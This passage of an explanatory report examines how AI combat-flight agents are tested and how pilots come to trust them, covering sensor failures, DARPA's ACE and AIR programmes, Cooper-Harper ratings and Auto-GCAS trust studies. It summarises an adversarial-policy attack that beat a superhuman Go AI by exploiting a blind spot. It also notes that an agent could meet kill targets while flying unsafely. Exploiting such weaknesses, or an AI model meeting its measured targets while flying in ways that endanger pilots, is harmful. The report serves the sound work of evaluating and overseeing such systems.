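Search also lists ways sensors go wrong. A radar warning receiver can report a threat that doesn't exist. A radar can give ambiguous readings of a target's distance and speed, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that stands out too little against the sky. If jamming blocks GPS, the aircraft must rely on inertial navigation, which can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, its estimate of its own position is off by about 740 metres after half an hour.

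A team can't cover all of these by adding random noise in training. Small random errors average out over several measurements, so an agent can learn to smooth them. But a false threat stays on the display, so an agent trained only with noise may turn away from a missile that doesn't exist.

Real sensors also change which tactics are good. A camera or radar covers only some directions, so a turn that would win with perfect information may lose sight of the opponent. The interception drone's developers gave their agent large rewards for keeping the target in view, and thought this had considerably influenced its behaviour. Falco was always given its opponent's position, so it had no need to learn to keep the opponent in view.

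HAVE HEAT, the X-62A's infrared intercepts of April 2026, showed that an agent can work from a live sensor. But it covered only one sensor on one aircraft, and as Search notes, sensors vary widely between aircraft types and even between versions of the same type. According to Lockheed Martin, Ron Fehlen, Sanchez's successor at Skunk Works, said the agents had used classified infrared data. The company may therefore be unable to publish how often the sensor lost its target, the figure an outsider would most need.

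### More opponents and longer range

In a two-against-two fight, each friendly aircraft can attack either opponent, so there are four ways to divide up the targets. In a four-against-four fight, there are 4⁴, or 256. The agents also have to avoid each other, share what they see and decide who shoots. Brigadier General Valpiani, the former commandant of the Test Pilot School, said a new pilot may need one or two years to become proficient in four-against-four fights.

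An agent that is excellent at one-on-one air combat may be bad at fights with more aircraft, because its reward function gave it points for getting behind the opponent but none for protecting a wingman or watching a second enemy. Winning more one-on-one fights would not teach it either skill.

At longer range the fight depends less on precise flying and more on when to shoot and when to turn away. A missile may take the better part of a minute to arrive, and the agent has to act before it knows the result. *BVR Gym* (2024), a training environment for combat beyond visual range, uses the same open-source flight model as the AlphaDogfight Trials and adds a missile that steers by proportional navigation. In its usual form, this rule is

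*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*,

where *a* is the missile's sideways acceleration, *V* the speed at which it closes on the target, and *ω* the rate at which the direction from missile to target is turning. *N* is a constant, often between 3 and 5. When *ω* is zero the two are on a collision course and the missile flies straight. With *N* at 4, a closing speed of 800 metres per second and a direction that turns by 2 degrees per second, the missile must pull about 11 g.

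An agent that trains against this rule can learn to make *ω* jump at the right moment, as a good pilot does, so that the missile has to turn hard and loses speed. But the agent may have fitted its timing to one value of *N*, and an enemy will keep the guidance rule of its newest missile secret. A commander would also learn little from a long record of dogfights about long-range combat or about several agents learning together. Gorton and colleagues, who work in Norwegian defence research, recommend that researchers put more emphasis on both.

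### Opponents that adapt

The conditions described so far do not change while the agent flies. A human enemy, however, will look for a weakness in the agent and use it repeatedly once he finds one.

Agents that learn by self-play can be vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies however strong they are, because they practise against opponents that resemble them. They don't learn to answer a strategy that no version of them has tried. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in the board game Go. They trained a program purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

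The attacking program beat KataGo without playing good Go. It let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts could learn the method and win with it unaided. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. KataGo's excellent results against strong, normal opponents had not revealed the weakness, and more games against such opponents would not have revealed it either.

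It is less certain whether an enemy air force could do the same to a combat agent. The researchers had a copy of KataGo and could play against it as often as they liked, while an enemy would see only a few real encounters unless it captured an aircraft or stole the software. Physics also limits how strange a fighter's manoeuvres can be. But a hundred uncrewed jets with identical software would share any weakness in it, so a trick that worked once could work against all of them until engineers changed the agent.

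### Two cases from crewed combat

Air forces had trouble predicting combat performance from tests long before they had AI agents trained by machine learning. The Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, was the main long-range weapon of American F-4 fighters in Vietnam. Pre-war trials led the services to expect most Sparrows to hit, but in combat only about one in ten brought down an aircraft, according to *Clashes*, Marshall Michel's (1997) history of the air war.

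The trials had mostly used high-flying targets that did not manoeuvre much, because the missiles were designed with bombers in mind. Over Vietnam, crews fired at small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. They often had to identify the target by eye first, which brought them so close that the missile had little distance in which to work. Rough handling and humidity also damaged missiles that would have worked on a test range. The US Navy's Ault Report (1968) examined the whole chain from factory to cockpit and found problems with maintenance and crew training as well as with the missiles. Because several conditions had changed at once, more firings at steady, high-flying targets would have made the pre-war estimate more precise but no better at predicting combat results.

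In 1977 the Air Force and Navy held two linked exercises at Nellis, AIMVAL and ACEVAL, to compare missile designs and to find out how the number of aircraft affects a fight. F-14s and F-15s, the newest and most expensive American fighters, flew against F-5s, small, cheap jets that played the enemy. The rules generally required pilots to identify an opponent by eye before shooting, which removed much of the advantage of the larger fighters' radars and long-range missiles. In the bigger fights, the two sides' losses became more equal.

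Critics of expensive fighters saw the scores as proof that cheap ones were nearly as good. Defenders replied that the rule requiring visual identification had decided the outcome. The scores could not settle the dispute because every fight was flown under that rule. The critics' reading would be more useful if a future war required visual identification, as Vietnam often had. The pilots also kept changing their tactics during the exercises. Barry Watts (1996), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, relays an analyst's conclusion that small equipment advantages tend to disappear as opponents adapt.

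Both cases are famous because something went wrong or caused an argument, so they are a selected sample. Historians write less about weapons that perform as well in war as they did in trials. British pilots, for example, hit with most of the AIM-9L Sidewinders they fired over the Falklands in 1982. The Sparrow shows that the gap between trials and combat can be very large, but not how often that happens.

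### Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements

DARPA set up Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the successor to ACE, to work on several of these changes. DARPA's *AIR* lists "previously avoided research dimensions", among them real sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and deception. Half of the programme develops tactics for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range, and the other half develops fast simulation models that represent their own uncertainty and improve with data. Testers could use such a model to find where its predictions are least reliable and concentrate their flights there.

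AIR's agents fly in ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM. The kit gives software access to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot aboard can turn it off with a switch. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying one of these jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. On the first flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back for the landing. Developmental testers had carried out most of the early VENOM flights, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

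Valpiani, who managed AIR until the end of that month, told Aerospace America that the agents would have "exactly the same sensors" as the rest of the fleet and no more information than a human pilot. They are to start with dogfights, then face single opponents at increasing distances, and then fight two against two and four against four. AIR plans to add electronic warfare at some point. Each stage adds roughly one difficulty, as is usual in flight testing.

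He also said all earlier research by DARPA and the Air Force had replaced some part of a pilot's real experience with simulation. That is true of ACE, but HAVE HEAT had used a live sensor and a live target three months earlier. AIR's agents will still fire and face simulated missiles, so AIR will not remove the uncertainty that limited Have Remy. Valpiani called the flights "kind of the final step in proving out the technology", though he said in DARPA's announcement that many hard questions remained about how combat AI performs and whether it deserves trust.

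By late 2026 AIR had answered few of them in public. In September Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still described combat beyond visual range as the next step. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reported that Valpiani's successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, spoke of moving from single aircraft to several as a plan. DARPA had spent over $132 million on AIR, more than three years on the VENOM kit, and thousands of hours on simulation, but had published no results from fights.

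### Which conditions the flights covered

A team can track all this in a table of conditions. For example, a commander might want to know in which conditions an agent could be relied on to manoeuvre into a good position against another aircraft. In the table below, the rows show what the agent knows about its opponent, the columns show whom it faces, and each cell lists the publicly reported flights of learned agents that covered that combination.

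| Information | One simulated opponent | One real aircraft | Two or more opponents | An opponent who has studied the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact data | ACE and AACO, December 2022 | ACE, September 2023 | Empty | Empty |
| Live sensor data | Not possible | Centaur, June 2025; HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Empty | Empty |
| Jammed, missing or false data | Empty | Centaur, in part | Empty | Empty |

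Live sensors can't detect a simulated aircraft, so one of the twelve cells doesn't count. Flights covered four of the other eleven. One of these four is doubtful, because Saab's team cut off command-and-control data from outside the aircraft but did not report disturbing Centaur's own sensors. Have Remy does not belong in the table, because its agents evaded a missile and did not manoeuvre against an aircraft. Several Collaborative Combat Aircraft practised long-range tactics together in October 2026, according to Shield AI, which makes their software, in Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. The agents' side had several aircraft, but nobody can assign the test to a column without knowing how many opponents they faced.

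The table overstates what the agents have shown in two ways. A filled cell means only that an agent flew under those conditions, and almost none of the teams published how well their agent did. The cells also cover different agents from different companies, so a table for any single agent would have even fewer filled cells. ACE succeeded with exact data and Centaur flew with live sensors, but these results do not show that one agent can do both.

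The table also leaves out most conditions, such as the range of the fight and the time of day. An empty cell does not mean that the agent would fail under those conditions, and engineers can sometimes infer its performance from a neighbouring cell. For example, an agent that copes with a live sensor against one real aircraft may well cope with brief gaps in the data, provided it has practised with such gaps in simulation. The inference is much weaker when two conditions change together, such as when a second opponent and jamming are both added.

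The last column would take the most preparation. The testers would have to give skilled pilots a copy of the agent and several weeks to practise against it, then record whether the pilots won more often at the end than at the beginning.

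## How pilots form a judgement

Pilots have to fly with or against a learned agent before anyone has tested it in every condition. They judge how it will behave in the untested conditions using habits their profession developed for assessing aircraft and other pilots.

### Test points, debriefs and a colleague's word

Test pilots agree before take-off what they will judge. The test card gives the height, speed and manoeuvre for each test point, and the team settles what would count as a good result. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* advises teams to define what the pilot must accomplish and in what circumstances, and to choose repeatable tasks that stress the system. Agreeing on all this beforehand makes it harder for pilots to change the criteria after landing to fit what the agent did well.

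Fighter pilots learn much of what they know in the debrief after a training fight. They reconstruct the fight from cockpit video and the recorded positions of the aircraft, and often spend far longer on this than on the fight. Nobody fired a real weapon, so they work out which shots would have hit. Then they trace the result back to the mistake that caused it. The losing pilot may have failed to see something, chosen the wrong response, or chosen the right one and flown it badly. Junior pilots may, by custom, correct senior ones, because a wrong account would teach everyone the wrong lesson.

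When the loser is a learned agent, pilots can reconstruct the fight more exactly because engineers can record the agent's every input and command. But pilots can't ask it what it expected the opponent to do. To find out why it turned left, for example, engineers have to change its inputs in simulation and see when it turns right instead. This is slower than asking a colleague, but it may be more reliable than a colleague's memory.

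Most pilots form their first opinion of a new system before they have flown with it. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied how 15 experimental test pilots came to trust the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. The researchers surveyed and interviewed the pilots, watched test missions from briefing to debrief, and joined them at meals and conferences. The pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. They also trusted Auto-GCAS more, even before flying it, when they thought well of its developers. DARPA relied on the same mechanism when it tried to win over other pilots by earning one fighter pilot's respect.

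Pilots are sensible to listen to a colleague who knows what matters in a cockpit and has a reputation to lose, but repeating his opinion adds no evidence. If 30 pilots in a squadron trust an agent because one weapons officer has flown against it four times, their trust still rests on four flights.

Pilots also pick up mistaken beliefs from colleagues. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, although none of the crashed aircraft had it. They also met pilots who thought they had flown with it but had used other systems. The researchers put this down to similar names, a confusing number of acronyms, the system's long history and perhaps rumours spread by its opponents. Learned agents could cause even more confusion because their software changes often. Two pilots who disagree about an agent may have flown against different versions of it.

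Test pilots are partly protected against this because they are trained to be sceptical. Eleven of the 15 marked on a graph how much they trusted Auto-GCAS, at first and at the end, compared with how capable they thought it was. Most started out trusting it too little, then moved close to the line where trust equals capability, and finished slightly below it. Because the pilots estimated both quantities themselves, the graph can show only that their trust came to match their own opinion of the system, not that it was well calibrated. Squadron pilots, who haven't been to test pilot school, may start out less sceptical.

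### The Cooper-Harper scale

Test pilots have a formal method for turning their opinion of an aircraft's handling qualities into a score. Handling qualities are the characteristics that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can carry out a task. Cooper and Harper designed the method in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (1969). After flying the task, the pilot answers up to three questions in order.

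| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Could you keep control throughout the task? | Score 10 | Go to the next question |
| Could you reach adequate performance with a tolerable workload? | Score 7, 8 or 9 | Go to the next question |
| Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? | Score 4, 5 or 6 | Score 1, 2 or 3 |

Low scores are good. Within each group of three, the pilot chooses mainly by how much he had to compensate, meaning how much extra effort and attention he needed to make up for the aircraft's faults. An aircraft gets a 4 if he reached the desired performance with moderate compensation, and a 6 if he needed extensive compensation to reach even adequate performance. It gets a 7 if he could not reach adequate performance but was in no danger of losing control, and a 9 if he could barely keep control.

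The team has to define "desired" and "adequate" performance before the flight. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the pilot approaches a runway well to one side of its centreline and has to swerve across shortly before landing. Desired performance means touching down within 10 feet of the centreline and between 1,000 and 1,500 feet past the start of the runway, while sinking at less than 4 feet per second. Adequate performance allows 27 feet from the centreline, a touchdown zone three times as long, and a sink rate of 7 feet per second.

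Suppose two aircraft both touch down 8 feet from the centreline, in the right zone and descending at 3 feet per second. The pilot corrected the first one's path without effort, but had to work hard to control the second all the way down. He might give the first a 2 and the second a 4. Instruments that recorded only the touchdown would show no difference. A pilot can get almost the same result from very different aircraft by working harder, which Cooper and Harper gave as one of several reasons to keep asking pilots. On a real mission, he might need that effort for the radio, the navigation or an enemy.

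The numbers are only shorthand, and their designers accepted that the gaps between them may be unequal. Going from 3 to 4 moves an aircraft out of the satisfactory group, while going from 4 to 5 does not, so averaging scores can be misleading. The pilot's comments are more useful because engineers can use them to work out what to fix. Scoring an aircraft is also separate from deciding whether to buy it. Cooper and Harper describe an airline pilot who, as a test subject, gave some aircraft 5s and 6s, meaning he considered them usable, but said his airline would refuse any aircraft that scored worse than 4½ on the landing approach.

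### Why a few raters are enough

Three trained pilots can say a good deal about how an aircraft handles, even though three people would be too few for most surveys. Bailey and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment in which a few pilots made long evaluations and a larger group made shorter ones. The two groups' ratings centred on the same values, but the larger group's comments were less consistent and less useful.

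This works partly because of how testers organise the ratings. They first show new raters good, bad and middling aircraft so that everyone understands the whole scale. They usually don't tell a pilot what they have changed, and they repeat about 10 to 20 per cent of the evaluations without warning to see whether he gives the same score. A typical evaluation has a practice run and two runs for the record, and the pilot can ask for a third if the first two disagree.

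The more important reason is that the pilot's difficulty is what the testers want to measure. When he reports that he had to work hard to hold the nose steady, he is describing what has just happened to him, not predicting anything. Trained pilots also have similar reaction times and techniques, so what is hard for one is usually hard for another.

Even so, the rating applies only to the task he flew. In 1977 the Space Shuttle made four uneventful test landings on a dry lakebed, and its handling seemed quite good. On the fifth landing, the first on a concrete runway, the pilot thought he would overshoot his touchdown point and tried to correct. His corrections and the Shuttle's delayed responses reinforced each other, and the Shuttle oscillated in pitch and roll and bounced along the runway. The first four landings had not revealed the fault because they hadn't required the same precision.

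### Why tactics are different

A team could ask three test pilots to watch an agent fight and score its tactics from 1 to 10. These scores would be much weaker evidence than Cooper-Harper ratings, despite looking similar.

A pilot who watches an agent turn towards its opponent has to predict whether the turn would beat a capable enemy. He can't judge it by his own effort, because he isn't compensating for anything. Three pilots from the same school could easily make the same mistake in their predictions. Blind and repeated ratings would show whether the pilots were consistent, but not whether their predictions were correct.

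Desired performance is also hard to define for a tactical decision. Everyone can agree on the touchdown zone before a landing, but in a dogfight the right turn depends on what the opponent does next, and an agent can decide well and still lose to a lucky shot. The team can measure the result of the fight, but a win doesn't show that each decision was good. To criticise a particular turn, a pilot has to say what would have happened if the agent had turned the other way, and he can't repeat the same moment to check.

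The scale still suits moments when a human has to take over. Bailey and colleagues recommend rating automation in three ways. Pilots first fly the automated task by hand, which teaches them what the automation has to do. Then they take over partway through and either finish the task or hand it back. Finally, the team makes the automation fail, and the pilots have to recover. Testers usually assume a pilot takes at least a second to react, and longer if the pilot is busy or has their hands off the controls.

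On the X-62A, a safety pilot could use the scale to rate how hard it is to recover from a steep turn after the agent disconnects. The team would again want to know how much effort the pilot needed. A good score would mean that taking over was easy, even if the agent had been about to lose.

### How pilots' comments changed an agent

*Autonomy for the World* describes how Shield AI, one of the four developers whose agents flew the X-62A for ACE, used pilots' comments. The account comes from an engineer on Shield AI's ACE team, and the company uses it to promote its software, so the successes in it are the developer's own claims.

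Before letting an agent fly, Shield AI expected it to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the fights it started as the attacker, and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started as the defender. It also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it used the gun. The limits for breaking off a live fight included a minimum height of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

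After each flight, engineers and test pilots discussed whether the agent had made the right decisions at the right time, how it had handled surprises, and whether pilots could anticipate what it would do. In early flights, the pilots found it closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, which made the fights difficult to fly. They suggested a rule of thumb that limited its closing speed based on its distance from the opponent. The engineers added this limit to the training, and Shield AI says the agent's precision and safety improved immediately.

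The company hasn't published the rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent may close no more than a twentieth of the remaining distance each second. It can close at 150 feet per second from 3,000 feet away, but at only 50 feet per second from 1,000 feet. An agent that kept up 150 feet per second would go from 3,000 feet to 1,000 feet in about 13 seconds and have little time left to avoid a collision or an overshoot. Under the rule, it would take about 22 seconds and be closing at 50 feet per second when it got there.

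The change makes sense and shows why pilots' comments are useful. An agent could pass the test for kills while flying in a way that would make any pilot unwilling to be near it. The pilots noticed this within a few flights, and they could suggest a remedy because they had learned to control their own closing speed.

Shield AI gives no figures for the agent's precision before and after the change, and it was altering the software between sorties, so other changes may have contributed. It also doesn't report whether the agent won less often. In the example, the opponent gets nine extra seconds to turn away or shake off the attack. A slower approach may still be the better tactic if it gives a steadier shot, but the team would have to compare the two versions against the same opponents to find out.

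### Predictable or surprising

The pilots had asked the agent to fly more like they would. Prince reports that Valpiani's testers also checked whether agents followed "all the same rules that we hold ourselves to as human pilots". Agents should clearly follow the safety rules, but it is less clear that they should also choose manoeuvres that pilots recognise.

Pilots have good reasons to want familiar behaviour. A safety pilot has a second or two to decide whether a strange manoeuvre is clever or faulty, and a wingman needs to know that the jet beside him won't turn across his path. Bailey and colleagues report a principle from research on automation that operators must be able to understand what an automated system is doing and predict what it will do next. Engineers on the Apollo programme found that automatic guidance for re-entry became harder for crews to monitor as its logic grew more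 complicated.

Javorsek, who managed ACE when it began, thought pilots could get used to a partner that they didn't fully control. In Nextgov's *Critical Update* he compared working with an agent to riding a horse, and said that beginners wrongly treated a horse as "a biological motorcycle". The comparison is helpful because a rider learns from experience what his horse is likely to do, without knowing what it is thinking. But he rides the same horse for years, whereas a software update can change how an agent behaves, and a pilot who has learned its habits may then have to start again.

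The argument for unfamiliar behaviour is that an agent that does only what pilots would do can beat them through precision and speed, but not through new tactics. Enemy pilots also know the standard manoeuvres and can prepare for them. Head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training, helped Falco win, and pilots would not have recognised some of the ways Have Remy's agents evaded missiles. If such a manoeuvre works, pilots who reject it because it looks wrong will make the agent worse.

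The team can resolve much of this conflict by working out who needs to predict what. A wingman has to know which airspace the agent will use, when it will break off, and that it won't point a weapon at him, but he doesn't need to know which way it will roll to escape a missile ten miles away. The team could hold the agent to strict rules near friendly aircraft and give it more freedom further away, especially when it flies an uncrewed jet.

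The team can also test how well pilots judge surprising manoeuvres. It could stop a recording just after the agent starts one, ask several pilots whether the manoeuvre will succeed, and compare their answers with the result. If the pilots who call such manoeuvres foolish are usually right, the team should listen to them, but if they are often wrong, their objections may reflect habit. The team would still have to repeat a successful manoeuvre against different opponents or missile models, since it might work only because of a flaw in one of them.

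### Secretary Kendall's flight

The best-known endorsement of ACE's agents came from Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, who flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024 with a safety pilot behind him. Hatch and Kozaitis, writing for the Air Force in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, report that Kendall completed a series of test points, each part of a dogfight, and that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

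According to the Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), the flight lasted about an hour and reached more than 550 miles per hour and 5 g. The agent fought a second F-16, flown by a human, and the two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, about the minimum separation that Shield AI describes. The Air Force's account refers to a "simulated threat", presumably because the second F-16 was playing the enemy.

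After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the still-learning agent to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He also said he had felt "no apprehension" when the jet began to manoeuvre aggressively, according to Flying.

The flight was a demonstration, and the organisers would probably not have chosen a passenger of his rank for a test they expected to go badly. Voice of America, which carried the same Associated Press report, says that he had come to Edwards to see the agent fly and to "make a public statement of confidence" in its future role. Because he had planned to express confidence before he flew, his statement is weak evidence that the flight convinced him. The Air Force let reporters watch on condition that they published nothing until the flight was over, citing operational security.

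His willingness to fly suggests that the people responsible for the X-62A were confident that its agent, safety trips and safety pilot would together bring a senior official back unharmed. ACE's earlier flights had already given good grounds for that confidence. One more success adds very little evidence about the agent itself. On its own, one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as low as 5 per cent.

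The flight adds even less to what is known about launching weapons. The agent had one opponent, already identified, and nobody was going to die. In war, the decision to launch also depends on whether the target is an enemy, whether the rules allow an attack, and what else the missile might hit. A passenger can see in an hour of dogfighting that an agent manoeuvres well, but not how it would decide these questions. Kendall had watched the agent manoeuvre and was extending his trust to its decisions about launching weapons, which the flight had hardly tested.

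He was also an engineer and former Army officer, not a fighter pilot. A fighter pilot in the front seat could at least have judged whether the agent missed opportunities or wasted energy, and answered colleagues' questions about it in a debrief.

### A system that earned pilots' trust

Auto-GCAS also takes control of a fighter, but it earned its reputation over a much longer period. Engineers and test pilots had worked on it for about 30 years when the Air Force began fitting it to squadron F-16s in September 2014. It is conventional software, not a learned agent, and its only task is to stop a working aircraft from flying into the ground when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

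The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover immediately, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until 1.5 seconds before a recovery would be too late, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g, and gives control back to the pilot when the danger has passed.

A rule based on time works better than a fixed height, because a steep dive needs far more room. If an aircraft with its wings level keeps its speed and reaches 5 g at once, the height it loses while pulling out is

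*height lost* = (*V*² / *g*) × ln((5 − cos *γ*) / 4),

where *V* is its speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *γ* the angle of the dive. At 200 metres per second, it loses about 134 metres from a 30-degree dive and 480 metres from a 60-degree dive. Adding the distance it falls in 1.5 seconds, the system would have to act at about 930 feet in the first case and 2,400 feet in the second. Real recoveries need more room, since the aircraft takes time to roll and to build up to 5 g. In two real cases over Nevada in which pilots lost consciousness under high g, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery.

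*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains the three rules that Auto-GCAS's designers followed. The system must do no harm, must not get in the pilot's way, and must avoid a collision, in that order of priority. It makes sense to put avoiding a collision last because pilots can turn Auto-GCAS off, and it can't save a pilot who has turned it off because it kept interrupting his attacks.

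To find out what would annoy pilots, the team had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up at the limit of their comfort. After each run the pilots rated their anxiety, so the team could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The results gave what the designers called a nuisance budget, the short period in which a pilot would no longer consider an automatic recovery premature but the aircraft could still clear the ground. This was a good use of a few expert raters because, as with handling qualities, the team wanted to know the pilots' own reaction, which only the pilots could report.

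### What the trust studies found

According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, a study led by Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, examined trust in Auto-GCAS from 2012 to 2014, just before the system entered service. Researchers from the Air Force and NASA took part. Lyons and colleagues and Koltai and colleagues both report on 15 test pilots from this project. These are apparently the same pilots, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent samples.

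The pilots cared most about false alarms. They accepted the system much more readily once they were satisfied that it wouldn't interfere, and they said it never pulled up sooner than they would have. They also trusted it because they had seen it work in tests and because its manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up at 5 g, was the one they had been trained to fly. In the survey, 64 per cent were comfortable with automation that did the whole job and told the pilot afterwards. Those with the least experience of Auto-GCAS were comfortable with less automation.

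Three of the 15 pilots thought Auto-GCAS would change how pilots flew, and one admitted that he had flown lower because of it, although the designers had assumed that pilots would fly exactly as before. Many of the pilots also thought the system would be good for their colleagues but didn't mention any benefit to themselves, and a pilot who thinks he will never need it may not keep it switched on. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashes into the ground weeded out weak pilots.

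The pilots disagreed about how much warning the system should give. Two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, move together on the pilot's display and meet when the aircraft is about to pull up. They make the system easier to predict, so the pilot can anticipate the recovery or make his own. They could also make it easier to misuse, because he could use them to see how low he can go. Developmental test pilots typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on.

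All 15 pilots had flown the system, and many had helped to develop it, so they may have been more favourable than other pilots. Researchers later studied squadron pilots. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during a first year of field research and asked, among other things, about the stories they had heard. The pilots generally thought well of the system, but the researchers also found factors that reduced trust. An online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots found that their trust depended on their own characteristics, the situation and what they had learned about the system. All these studies relied on pilots' own reports, while ACE also tried to measure trust with sensors.

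Few pilots will ever need Auto-GCAS to save them, so stories about the pilots it has saved matter. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, in one of the first saves, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before he would have hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count for the F-16, with 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither source gives an end date for its count, so the difference may be a single later save. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, including an F-22 whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

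The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The count of saves can't confirm this, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. But each save is unusually convincing. If an aircraft is diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot, for example, it would clearly have crashed had the system not pulled it up.

### From avoiding the ground to fighting

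Some officials and developers hope that pilots who have accepted Auto-GCAS will find it easier to accept a learned agent. Their acceptance of Auto-GCAS does show that fighter pilots aren't opposed in principle to software that takes the controls. They accept it because it acts rarely, when they would want to act themselves, and in a way they know.

A tactical agent makes decisions throughout the fight, often when the pilot could make them too. The designers of Auto-GCAS could ask pilots how late a recovery should start and build the answer into the system. Asking pilots how late an agent should break off an attack would give less useful answers, because the right moment depends on an enemy who may be trying to deceive both the pilot and the agent, and who can change tactics when the old ones stop working.

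Pilots would also find it harder to recognise success. If an agent turns away from a missile and survives, the missile might have missed anyway, and if it loses the fight, the turn might still have been the best choice available. A squadron could fly with the agent for years and still have no example as clear as that of the unconscious pilot whose jet pulled itself out of a dive.

Agent designers can still learn from Auto-GCAS. They can find out what pilots consider an interruption before setting the agent's limits, give pilots first-hand experience of the agent, and look for pilots who take greater risks because they trust it. But a pilot's trust in Auto-GCAS is a better reason to trust the X-62A's safety trips, which work in a similar way, than to trust the agents those trips disconnect.

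## Measuring pilots' trust

Pilots can't fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, and their answers after landing may depend on how the fight ended. ACE therefore tried to measure trust during the flight, from what pilots did, where they looked and how hard they were working. To calibrate that trust, a team also has to compare it with how good the agent is.

### When trust is misplaced

SoarTech, an American company that develops military AI, worked on this comparison for dogfights. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presented its approach, which uses a test by the researchers Okamura and Yamada. Call the agent's probability of winning *A*, the pilot's probability of winning by hand *M*, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's probability *T*. Then

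over-trust: *T* > *M* > *A*

under-trust: *T* < *M* < *A*

Suppose a pilot wins 60 per cent of his fights and believes the agent wins 75 per cent, when it actually wins only 45. He will let it fly, and his chance of winning will be 15 percentage points lower than if he had flown himself. If he believes the agent wins 45 per cent when it actually wins 75, he will fly himself, and his chance of winning will be 15 points lower than if he had let the agent fly.

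The test measures only the pilot's choice, so it misses errors that don't affect that choice. If the agent's win rate is 65 per cent and the pilot believes it is 95, he is still right to let it fly, and the test finds no over-trust. But the same error can lead to a wrong choice when conditions change. If jamming cuts the agent's win rate to 50 per cent and the pilot lowers his estimate by the same 15 points, to 80, he will still let the agent fly when he shouldn't.

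The test also measures only the dogfight, whereas in ACE's concept the agent flies so that the pilot can manage a larger battle. A pilot who wins 65 per cent of dogfights by hand may be right to use an agent that wins 60 per cent if he uses the time this frees to warn a wingman. A team could allow for this by counting successful missions instead of dogfights won, but missions take longer to fly and their success is harder to define.

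The hardest part is estimating *A* and *M*. If the agent's true win rate were 60 per cent and the pilot's 50, the team would need nearly 400 fights by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a few dozen fights, a team can recognise over-trust only when the agent is much worse than the pilot.

### Nine pilots in the L-29

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory flies the L-29, an old two-seat jet trainer, with cockpit sensors that record the pilot's physical reactions. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues used live flights to look for signs of trust that a computer could calculate during the fight. They describe this as the first such measurement in realistic flight. The Test Pilot School paid for the research and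 supplied the pilots. Patrick Highland is apparently the officer who took over DARPA's AIR programme in 2026.

Nine pilots took part in the experiment, which consisted of nine short dogfight scenes, called vignettes. The pilot monitored an agent that was supposedly flying his aircraft against an opponent, while he also worked on a mission-management task. The researchers recorded his eye movements, his mental workload and how well he did the task.

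Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes how the laboratory flew the L-29 for ACE. An AI generated the control inputs and a safety pilot in the front cockpit carried them out, so the pilot in the back seat felt as if the AI were flying. Highland's experiment presumably worked the same way.

This was a sensible way to start, because the laboratory could study trust before anyone had an agent fit to control a jet, and could show every pilot much the same behaviour. But a human who follows commands from a display may smooth out a jerky command or refuse a dangerous one. The pilot in the back also knew that a colleague was sitting in front of him, so if he stayed calm during a close pass, he may have been trusting the colleague rather than the agent.

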